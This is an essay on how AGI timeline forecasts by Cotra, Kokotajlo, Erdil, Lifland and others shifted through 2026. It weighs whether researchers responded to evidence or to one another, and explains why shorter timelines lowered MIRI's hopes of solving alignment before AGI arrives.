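The median horizon length in Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis was 8.8 hours. With the same model size and number of data points, Kokotajlo's recipe needs about 1/16,000 as much compute.

By 2023 Cotra had accepted most of this. Large language models plus a lot of tinkering now seemed to her the default route to transformative AI, and she counted Kokotajlo among the few people who had been more right than she was in 2020 about how it would be built and how fast things would go. But she expected more of what she called schlep, the tedious work of turning an impressive model into something that does a job reliably. She said the products of 2023 were about what she had naively imagined for 2021, so for her ChatGPT and its successors were partly evidence of delay.

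They also read GPT-4 differently. Kokotajlo focused on how good it already was at coding. He thought his team at OpenAI, which was trying to make the company's models more capable, could go about ten times faster with an AI that worked like a remote engineer at ten times human speed. He didn't think getting from GPT-4 to such an AI would take ten years and 10,000 times as much training compute. Cotra thought those figures sounded about right. She was more struck by how poorly GPT-4 learned things that weren't in its training data. People evolved to hunt on the savannah but can run companies, and she saw no similar adaptability in language models.

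Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed that spending on compute could grow quickly for a few more years, until a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars and chip factories could no longer keep up. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be able to do the remote jobs before then. Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She said the difference between 25% and 50% is hard to argue about because a fairly small piece of evidence can account for it.

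Erdil accepted more of their reasoning than his median of 40 years suggests. He gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered, and said that if he were sure of it he would roughly agree with Cotra. If the model was importantly wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. If Cotra's forecast gave an 80% chance of AGI within 40 years, for example, giving it half the weight would contribute 40 percentage points, and the other half of Erdil's forecast would need to give only a 20% chance to bring the total to 50%. He also gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

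Erdil also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate how long a project will take when they imagine it step by step, but that this is no reason to expect a measured trend to slow down. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, and had already doubled the time to reach his estimate of 2027. Erdil preferred to multiply the estimated time, and he trusted his own reasoning on such an unfamiliar subject less than the other two trusted theirs. Of the GPT-4 results, he most remembered a report that it couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He expected similar odd gaps in ability to keep AI from replacing people in ordinary jobs for a long time.

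In the meantime, Erdil's median scenario was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years and that individual AI companies would earn about $30 billion a year in ten. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, in less than two years, and by late 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running well above $30 billion a year. Both came much sooner than he expected, and he has since cut his estimate from 40 years to 30. But his main claim was that AI could do all this and still be unable to take over most remote jobs, and neither result contradicts that.

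### Whom the new models moved

How far a new model can shorten someone's timeline depends on how surprising it is to them. By Bayes' rule,

P(AGI soon | new model) ≤ P(AGI soon) / P(new model).

If someone in 2021 was 90% sure that a chatbot like ChatGPT would exist by the end of 2022, seeing it could multiply their probability of early AGI by at most 1.11. If they gave it only a 20% chance, seeing it could multiply that probability by up to five. In either case, the probability wouldn't change if they thought such a chatbot was just as likely to exist by then if AGI was far off.

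At the end of the conversation, Kokotajlo made up a sequence of events leading to superintelligence in 2026 and asked the others how likely AGI by 2027 would seem to them after each step.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| An assistant built on it, as big a sensation as ChatGPT | 65% | 37% | 12% |
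| A still better model that can play some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker, and researchers at AI companies get twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The first step is another advance like GPT-4, and only Cotra changes her estimate in response. Kokotajlo already expected such an advance. Erdil also expected better models, but he doubted that they could do whole jobs, and a better model alone would be little evidence that they could. Erdil makes most of his change at the last step, which he took to mean an AI that could run the whole company. He said he would be far below 95% if it could do only the research.

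Published records show that several Oxford researchers already had medians in the early 2030s in 2017, as did the few people who were then arguing for scaling. Kokotajlo joined them in 2020 and 2021, and Cotra shortened her timeline substantially in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took perhaps two years off Kokotajlo's date and gave some of MIRI's staff another reason to worry. They had a much larger effect on people who had still expected AGI around the middle of the century and hadn't closely followed what language models could do, such as Barnett and many of the machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Lifland had made the first half of his move before ChatGPT came out, but the two releases probably prompted the second half.

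## Did researchers respond to evidence or to one another?

One of Barnett's reasons for shortening his timeline was that almost everyone else was shortening theirs. This makes sense if the others have seen evidence he hasn't, but it can also lead a group to count the same evidence several times. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within fifteen years, then sees a result that triples the odds and raises her estimate to 43%. Ben hears about this and shortens his timeline too. If Ada treats Ben's change as new evidence and triples the odds again, she reaches 69% on the basis of a single result.

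People in the field have accused each other of following the crowd toward short timelines, and also of following it toward long ones.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the first accusation in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, a year before GPT-3. She described an AI organization that said AGI would probably come within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them would help people build AGI sooner. Her colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

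Taylor argued that funding encourages short timelines, because a project that promises results soon is easier to fund. The head of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion, but by 2013 many people considered it a failure. Fear of rivals can have the same effect. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project, on which it spent about $400 million. American companies and the Defense Department responded with large programs of their own. The Japanese project missed most of its goals, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get government money.

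She also thought the field punished its critics. When Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, prominent researchers told him to propose an alternative or stop complaining. She argued that if only people with their own plan for AGI may criticize the existing one, every accepted view will include some reason to expect AGI soon.

Taylor mostly had unconscious bias in mind, not conscious lying, and she allowed that a few researchers might have good private evidence. Scott Alexander objected in the comments that "scam" was the wrong word. He also said that most people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines. Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, since a technology with great risks makes their advice more valuable.

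Others thought she had the direction of the pressure backwards. Long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019, and those who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding worried that hype would cause another. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who had dismissed Marcus, is unlikely to have done so to protect short timelines, because he was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off.

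Part of the disagreement was technical. In the comments, Taylor defended a draft model with a 99% chance that training human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero took games of Go. One critic put the chance at about 50% and couldn't see where the 99% came from. Someone who accepts the 99% figure will naturally look for a social explanation of why others expect AGI soon.

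The commenters had more sympathy for her complaint about secrecy, though they disagreed about what to do. One compared AGI to nuclear weapons, arguing that a physicist who explained why a bomb was possible would have helped others build it. Another suggested that people could at least publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they were holding back. A newsletter writer who reviewed the essay agreed that incentives distort timelines. He said he put significant probability on short timelines himself, but wouldn't explain why because the reasons were too complicated.

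Taylor was right that these pressures exist, but listing them can't show which way they push overall. Her examples also came from projects that failed, while the systems she doubted improved much faster than she expected. One of the 2019 commenters said six years later that the "AI boosters" had been right about the direction, whatever their motives. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, still blames the safety community for accepting too much hype. He argues that people who warned AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. Their warnings could have had that effect even if their forecasts were good.

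### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Yudkowsky made the opposite accusation, that before ChatGPT Open Philanthropy had promoted median AGI timelines of 30 years or more, and let them control its funding, because they were respectable. He mainly cited Cotra's biological anchors report and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the funder's view and would affect MIRI's chances of getting money.

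Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest but didn't realize how hard it is to form beliefs that aren't shaped by what funders and friends approve of. Before ChatGPT, people who predicted AGI soon could get contemptuous looks, but afterward, he argued, people lost credibility for having long timelines. He therefore asked only for evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's public support. He wouldn't count staff members' freedom to disagree as evidence.

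People who had worked at Open Philanthropy or advised it gave several answers. One had the impression that most of its AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. Many staff members thought extra work would do more good in those scenarios. A funder can reasonably think this even if its median estimate for AGI is late, because if AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on safety by then and each additional project will matter more.

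Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who did much of the engineering said it was nearly final well before ChatGPT. By this account, Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent the next year adding features and answering feedback. The publication date is therefore weak evidence that he was waiting for short timelines to become acceptable.

Superforecasters were also further off than Open Philanthropy on training spending. Cotra's 2020 report projected a $1 billion training run in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If Open Philanthropy had copied respectable outside opinion, its forecast should have been much lower.

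Yudkowsky answered that institutions can signal which kinds of disagreement they want. He said that Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views gave all its prize money to critics who argued for longer timelines or lower risk. He also said that forecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If he meant the superforecasters' tournament, he understated their forecast, which was at least 5%. Christiano had put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%.

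The published record supports part of Yudkowsky's charge. In 2021, Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was about 2060, later than Cotra's, as Yudkowsky remembered. But in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT, Cotra published a median of 2040, which was 18 years away. So at least one of the two researchers he treated as typical of Open Philanthropy had moved well below 30 years when, by his account, such short timelines were still embarrassing. The claim about funding is harder to check because it rests on participants' memories, and nobody in the exchange produced a breakdown of grants by assumed timeline.

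Not everyone agreed that Cotra had been wrong. One commenter, using her demanding definition of transformative AI, still put the median arrival date at about 2045.

### What people kept private

The confidential 2018 talk on short timelines by people close to Open Philanthropy is relevant to both accusations. The person who described it thought secrecy had significantly affected how Open Philanthropy's beliefs looked from outside. If its advisers kept their shortest timelines private, then its published reports made Open Philanthropy and the people around it seem to expect AGI later than they did. MacAskill also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

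Taylor heard people claim short timelines but withhold their reasons, while Yudkowsky read public statements of long timelines and concluded that the funder believed them. Both could have been describing the same group fairly accurately. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether a private argument was good, and insiders could change one another's minds without anyone writing down why.

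A 2019 commenter suggested that public debate could favor long timelines even if the unpublished arguments for short ones were stronger. People who thought AGI was far away could publish all their arguments, while people who thought it was near might stay silent to avoid helping anyone build it.

### Forecasters who admit it

Lifland gave the clearest admission of social influence. In mid-2024 he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2038 to 2035. He told AI Futures Project readers that he had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had tried to correct for this kind of influence by discounting the views of people in AI safety.

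Kokotajlo's record has similar entries. In February 2025 he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 after hearing an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He added that recent events, such as slower gains from training larger models on text, had probably made him receptive to it. In August 2025 he forecast the end of 2029 after a good conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

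A comment on the LessWrong copy of AI Futures Project's first 2026 update shows how other people's estimates can become reference points. The commenter first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but after looking more closely at his own estimates, he found he was instead close to Lifland.

A good argument from a colleague is evidence, so researchers needn't be ashamed of being persuaded by one. Kokotajlo could say what Lifland's argument was, so other people can judge whether it should have changed his mind. They can't do that when a researcher's only explanation is having spent time around people with shorter timelines.

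### How to tell the causes apart

Forecasters were more likely to be responding to evidence if they changed their forecasts soon after a particular result that should have surprised them. Lifland's change in July 2022 looks like a response to evidence, because it came within weeks of the surprising MATH result. No result justified the rise in the Metaculus median in 2021, so that change fits poorly. But timing alone can't show whether researchers were responding to evidence or to one another, because a famous release also gets everyone talking at once.

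Another check is whether groups that don't talk to each other move together. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a crowd's agreement is worth. If n forecasters make errors of similar size and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ = 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.98. Adding more LessWrong users to a Metaculus question therefore does little good if they all read the same posts.

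By this standard, the evidence from 2022 is mixed. Metaculus users and Cotra shortened their timelines a lot that year, while the machine learning researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey hardly changed theirs and the superforecasters stayed near 2060. Most of those machine learning researchers were outside the safety community, and they too shortened their timelines a lot after ChatGPT, when they had seen for themselves some of what the safety community had been reacting to. This suggests that people in the safety community were not just responding to one another in 2022.

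The best test is to check whether the steps people predicted on the way to AGI come true, because agreement among friends can't make that happen. This test also counts against short timelines, because the researchers who argued in 2017 that AGI was five years away were wrong about the date, and one of Ord's colleagues had a median of 2024.

### What happened to the forecasts after GPT-4

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Many newspapers treated it as a prediction for 2027, but *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later dates. It suggests reading the scenario as one at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

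| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2025 both medians moved later. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. These changes are good evidence that they weren't just saying what their audience wanted to hear, since they had recently become famous for a story with 2027 in the title, and the later dates brought headlines about an expert postponing the end of the world.

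The two forecasters' medians also moved closer together, from 11 years apart in January 2024 to about four years apart two years later. By then they were building a model together, so shared evidence and mutual influence would each have narrowed the gap, and the medians alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

A forecaster should not be able to predict which way their own estimate will move. If Ada gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance today, the average of the probabilities she might hold next year should also be 30%. Otherwise, she should change her estimate now. From 2018 to 2024, Kokotajlo's median only moved earlier or stayed the same, which suggests that he was either repeatedly surprised or too slow to react. By 2026, he had moved it in both directions.

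Timelines began to shorten again early that year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It had previously found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a revised test with longer tasks showed growth of about tenfold a year since 2024. In April, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

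Others were surprised as well. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the blog Planned Obsolescence, checks predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and later thought it had, though on a closer look this was more ambiguous.

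In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written earlier in 2026, Todd thought it was still too early to tell whether AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's model Mythos was a big improvement, but it was one data point, and the company might have achieved it with an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't sustain.

In August the AI Futures group made its timelines slightly shorter and changed its method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they tracked how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and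 the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be three times as fast in a year.

### The November 2026 update

METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published their findings on November 5, 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The figure on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which answered Todd's main doubt. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

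Five days later the AI Futures group published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for five months later. In the group's earlier scorecard, this uplift had been the part of the scenario furthest behind schedule, at only 17% of the predicted level.

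All the update's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given such a researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

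They compared several ways of getting a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

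The dates are quite close, but they all depend on recent data from AI companies, mostly Anthropic. The full model gave later dates when the group kept only runs that also had an acceleration of 1.2 in May.

The update clearly followed a result with a known date. The result was surprising, since even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. But a very surprising measurement is more likely to be wrong. Suppose METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is true rises only to 25%. If METR would report it falsely only 2% of the time, the chance rises to 63%. How far researchers should update therefore depends heavily on how much they trust METR's estimate.

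Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed about some of it, and that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market debut ever. The debut created an incentive Taylor would have recognized, although METR takes no payment for its work and Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for the industry to slow down.

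Taylor would also have recognized Anthropic's secrecy. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Taylor's colleague had laughed at nearly the same justification. But this time an outside group had seen the evidence and could say what it concluded. In 2019, a commenter on Taylor's essay had similarly suggested finding someone both sides trust.

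Some people thought the report shouldn't have changed so many minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and later one of about 1.7 times for another model, and asked why people had waited for METR to say it. It was partly reasonable to wait for METR to check what Anthropic said about itself. But many forecasters changed their estimates in the same week after reading the same report, so their agreement adds little to what METR found.

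Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worried that some people were going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### What would prove the new forecasts wrong?

The simplest test of the main forecast comes at the end of 2027. The forecast will have failed if AI companies would still rather keep their best human researchers than rely on AI alone, and nobody has deliberately slowed down. That wouldn't refute all the reasoning behind it. For example, one forecaster might give a 70% chance that an AI able to replace those researchers will arrive by then, and another might give 30%. If it doesn't arrive, the odds shift toward the second forecaster by a factor of 70/30, or about 2.3. If it still hadn't arrived by the end of 2028, that would be much stronger evidence. Mowshowitz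 would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies had nothing close to such an AI by then without a slowdown.

The forecast that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028 is harder to refute, because someone who gives it a 35% chance already thinks it probably won't happen.

Some evidence should arrive sooner. In the model's median run, the superhuman researcher appears in February 2027, so by spring the acceleration due to AI should be well above 1.7. If a similar review then finds 1.3, or still finds 1.7, the explosive versions of the forecast will look much less plausible. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view changed several times during the review. A clear bottleneck in any of the three would also count against the forecast.

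Self-reported productivity is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast. Arguably, the "AI as a coworker" step in Kokotajlo's 2023 sequence has now happened, but it came later than he imagined and leaves less time for the remaining steps.

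The exception for a deliberate slowdown could make the forecast hard to judge. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. If companies slow down a little and the AI researcher doesn't arrive, the forecasters can say the condition wasn't met, while their critics can say the system would never have arrived anyway. The group could avoid most of this argument by stating in advance how large a slowdown would count. Secrecy creates a similar problem, because a company could have such a system for months before anyone outside knew.

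Yudkowsky complained in 2025 that calling the scenario *AI 2027* would damage its authors' credibility when 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that it wasn't his favorite title, and that they would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. The group spent most of 2025 explaining that they didn't expect AGI in 2027, but they now have a forecast that can be tested against events in that year.

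## Why did shorter timelines make it seem implausible that a technical solution would arrive first?

Alignment researchers who expect AGI around 2060 have time to spend ten years on an approach that fails and then try another, but those who expect it around 2030 probably don't. As forecasts moved earlier, many people in the safety community stopped believing that anyone would work out how to build safe AI before somebody built dangerous AI. MIRI is the clearest example because it had focused almost entirely on finding a technical solution and usually published its reasons when it changed strategy.

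### The odds in a race

The argument compares how long researchers need to find a technical solution with how long developers need to build AGI. Suppose each arrives at a constant yearly rate, s for the solution and a for AGI. If s is 1/30, the solution takes 30 years on average. Suppose also that the two dates are independent, so that an early solution makes early AGI neither more nor less likely. Whenever the first of them arrives, the odds that it is the solution are s to a, which gives

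P(solution first) = s / (s + a).

Nobody knows how long a technical solution would take, so any numbers are only illustrative. If the solution takes 30 years on average and AGI takes 35, the solution comes first 54% of the time. If AGI's average drops to 10 years and the solution's stays the same, the chance falls to 25%.

A constant rate is generous to alignment, because it allows for a solution next year. Suppose instead that the research takes at least 15 years, however many people work on it, and then 15 more on average. The average is still 30 years. But now the solution can come first only if AGI stays away for the first 15 years, so

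P(solution first) = e^(−15a) × (1/15) / (1/15 + a).

If AGI takes 35 years on average, this is 0.65 × 0.70, or 46%. If AGI takes 10 years, it is 0.22 × 0.40, or 9%.

| Time the solution needs | AGI takes 35 years on average | AGI takes 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years on average | 92% | 77% |
| 30 years on average | 54% | 25% |
| At least 15 years, then 15 more on average | 46% | 9% |
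| 300 years on average | 10% | 3% |

(At constant rates, average waits of 35 and 10 years for AGI mean medians of about 24 and 7 years.)

Timelines matter most to people who think alignment is hard but could be solved with a few decades of work. Someone who thinks it would take centuries already had little hope, and someone who thinks it would take three years can stay fairly optimistic even if AGI is near.

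The arrival dates of AGI and a technical solution are surely linked. More capable AI gives alignment researchers better systems to study, and perhaps better assistants, so a solution might come sooner if AGI does. Alignment research can also bring AGI closer if its findings help developers improve AI. And a solution doesn't help if the company that builds AGI hasn't heard of it or won't accept the drawbacks of using it.

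### Work that more people can't speed up

In the example, the 15-year minimum is the main reason a technical solution is unlikely to arrive first. In 2022 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in *A note about differential technological development* why he thought alignment had such a minimum. He was answering researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but argued that it helped alignment even more.

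In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought a more realistic figure was 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but adding more people to a piece won't finish it sooner.

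If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. But if a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work and also brings AGI two years closer, AGI arrives in 24 years, when each of the long pieces is still a year from completion. The project has then made success impossible, despite doing nine-tenths of the work as measured in person-years. Soares called the scarce resource serial time.

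He expected finding the right concepts to be the slow part. Scientific fields often form around subtly wrong ideas, and replacing those ideas can take a new generation that was trained in them but isn't attached to them. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, both of which he thought needed someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basics. If alignment needs three rounds of such rethinking, five years won't be enough even if the whole world works on it. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people, who might one day work out what an artificial mind is thinking.

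Soares also doubted that alignment researchers "stack", in the sense that a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer with a real vision started a new line of research instead of joining an existing one.

He made up the 25-year figure and called it optimistic. His median estimate for AGI was less than "decades" away, so if the figure were right, the pieces of research that take that long would probably come too late. But his evidence that alignment is mostly serial is a few famous cases from mathematics and physics. Researchers in more practical fields often make things work long before anyone has the right theory, and nobody has measured which kind of problem alignment is.

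A commenter replying to Soares on LessWrong questioned whether total time is the right thing to count. The commenter thought the key period runs from when people understand the basic shape of what will become AGI to when AI is strongly superintelligent, and guessed that each doubling of that period is worth perhaps 0.5–1% of the future's value. On this view, a year of alignment research after GPT-3 may be worth more than a year in 2005, when researchers had to guess what AGI would look like. Losing years from the middle of the century would then matter less than the race formula implies, as long as that key period isn't shorter too.

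Slow steps can hold back AI developers as well. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* looks at what happens once AI systems do the research themselves. If enough of the work has to happen in sequence, progress explodes more slowly or not at all, even as more simulated researchers are added. Unlike alignment researchers, though, developers have so far been able to get better models by paying for more compute, as the scaling laws describe, without waiting for anybody to have a new idea.

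### A theory for the wrong kind of AI

AI researchers may well replace deep learning with something else if AGI is fifty years away, but if it is ten years away they have much less time to do so, and AGI will probably look like a larger version of what already exists. MIRI wrote in April 2017 that shorter timelines led it to put more of its probability on AGI that shares features with present-day machine learning.

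This was awkward because MIRI had made its best progress elsewhere. Soares scored each of its research areas from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"). The area that included logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims) got a 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Error tolerance got a 1 in both years, and value specification (getting the right goals into a system) got a 1 and then a 2. MIRI filed most of its research on advanced machine learning systems under these last two areas.

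People around MIRI had foreseen the difficulty. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Someone who cared about safety from the beginning would design something very different. AlphaGo and GPT-3 made this worry more pressing because they were evidence that the fast route worked.

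Shorter timelines hurt the odds even more if they also make a finished theory less likely to apply to the AGI that developers build. Suppose, again just for illustration, that the theory has a 50% chance of applying if AGI takes 35 years, but only 20% if it takes 10. In the example with a 15-year minimum, the chance of having a usable solution in time then falls from 23% to about 2%.

### MIRI tries to go faster

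MIRI first reacted to shorter timelines by working harder on the technical problem. In April 2017 it expected fewer important new players to enter AI before AGI, so it put more effort into its relationships with existing ones, especially OpenAI and DeepMind. It was also working on a research project with DeepMind. Soares handed most of his management duties to a colleague so he could do more research, and MIRI began recruiting software engineers to test ideas quickly.

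It planned to keep its new exploratory research private at least through late 2017, partly because publishing might help others build AGI sooner and leave less time for alignment, and partly because researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to weigh the danger of every result.

At this point, MIRI still had some hope. It described alignment as the sort of problem that might need a major research effort over several years, and thought such an effort might come close to being enough. Even a forecast of AGI by 2035 left time for an effort of that length.

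That December, MIRI (2017) set out for its donors how things could go well. It started from a good long-run outcome and asked repeatedly what would most likely have led to it. In forward order, the main steps were:

1. Leading developers choose an approach to AGI that lets people understand how the system works.
2. A careful project, with strong security, trustworthy leadership and closed research, gets far enough ahead of its rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.
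3. The project builds a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the abilities it needs for the next step.
4. It uses that system for a small set of science and engineering tasks and develops a technology that ends the "acute risk period", when AGI could cause a catastrophe at any time.
5. People then take as long as they need to solve the rest of the alignment problem and decide what future they want.

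The last step reduced how much people had to solve before AGI. MIRI had earlier hoped for an AI that could be trusted to act on humanity's behalf without supervision, which would require a nearly complete solution. According to a commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025), MIRI deliberately switched to the more limited goal around 2016, though the commenter wasn't sure of the date.

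The early steps still needed a lot of time. MIRI thought people couldn't make most kinds of AGI safe after the fact without delays of several years, so developers had to choose a suitable design well in advance. It wanted them to be able to explain the purpose of all the system's advanced thinking, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no hidden weaknesses. It knew of no project that met its conditions for the second step. Short timelines harm these steps most, because developers who are ten years from AGI have probably already settled on an approach, and a lead of several years is hard to keep when many companies are close behind.

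MIRI called this its "mainline" success scenario, the most plausible story of how things could turn out well, but didn't claim it would probably happen. Donors liked it enough to give $2.5 million, twice the highest target, and MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff in two years.

### "Largely failed"

MIRI responded to the rise of deep learning by looking for a foundation for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks by gradually adjusting their parameters. MIRI thought that networks trained this way were too hard to understand, and that its best chance was to find a practical alternative before somebody scaled up such a network to AGI.

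In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

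Soares said they had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how difficult alignment seemed. The field was "working under a deadline", so MIRI would do better to drop slow work and look for something that could still influence the first AGI systems. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the research, some moved on to other experiments and some left.

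Money was not the main obstacle. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, about four times as much as in 2016, and donors had given so much that it skipped its winter fundraiser. This fits Soares's later claim that more people and money can't speed up the most important work, though we would expect much the same if the idea behind the research was wrong.

GPT-3 had come out seven months earlier. MIRI didn't mention it as a reason, but it must have made the bet look worse. Anyone who found a safer foundation for AI would now also have to make it competitive with a method that kept improving as companies spent more on it.

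The research was secret, so outsiders can't judge how close it came. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee giving a personal view described an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021, which was probably the last part of this effort. The employee still thought the push had been the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

### Yudkowsky's essays of 2022

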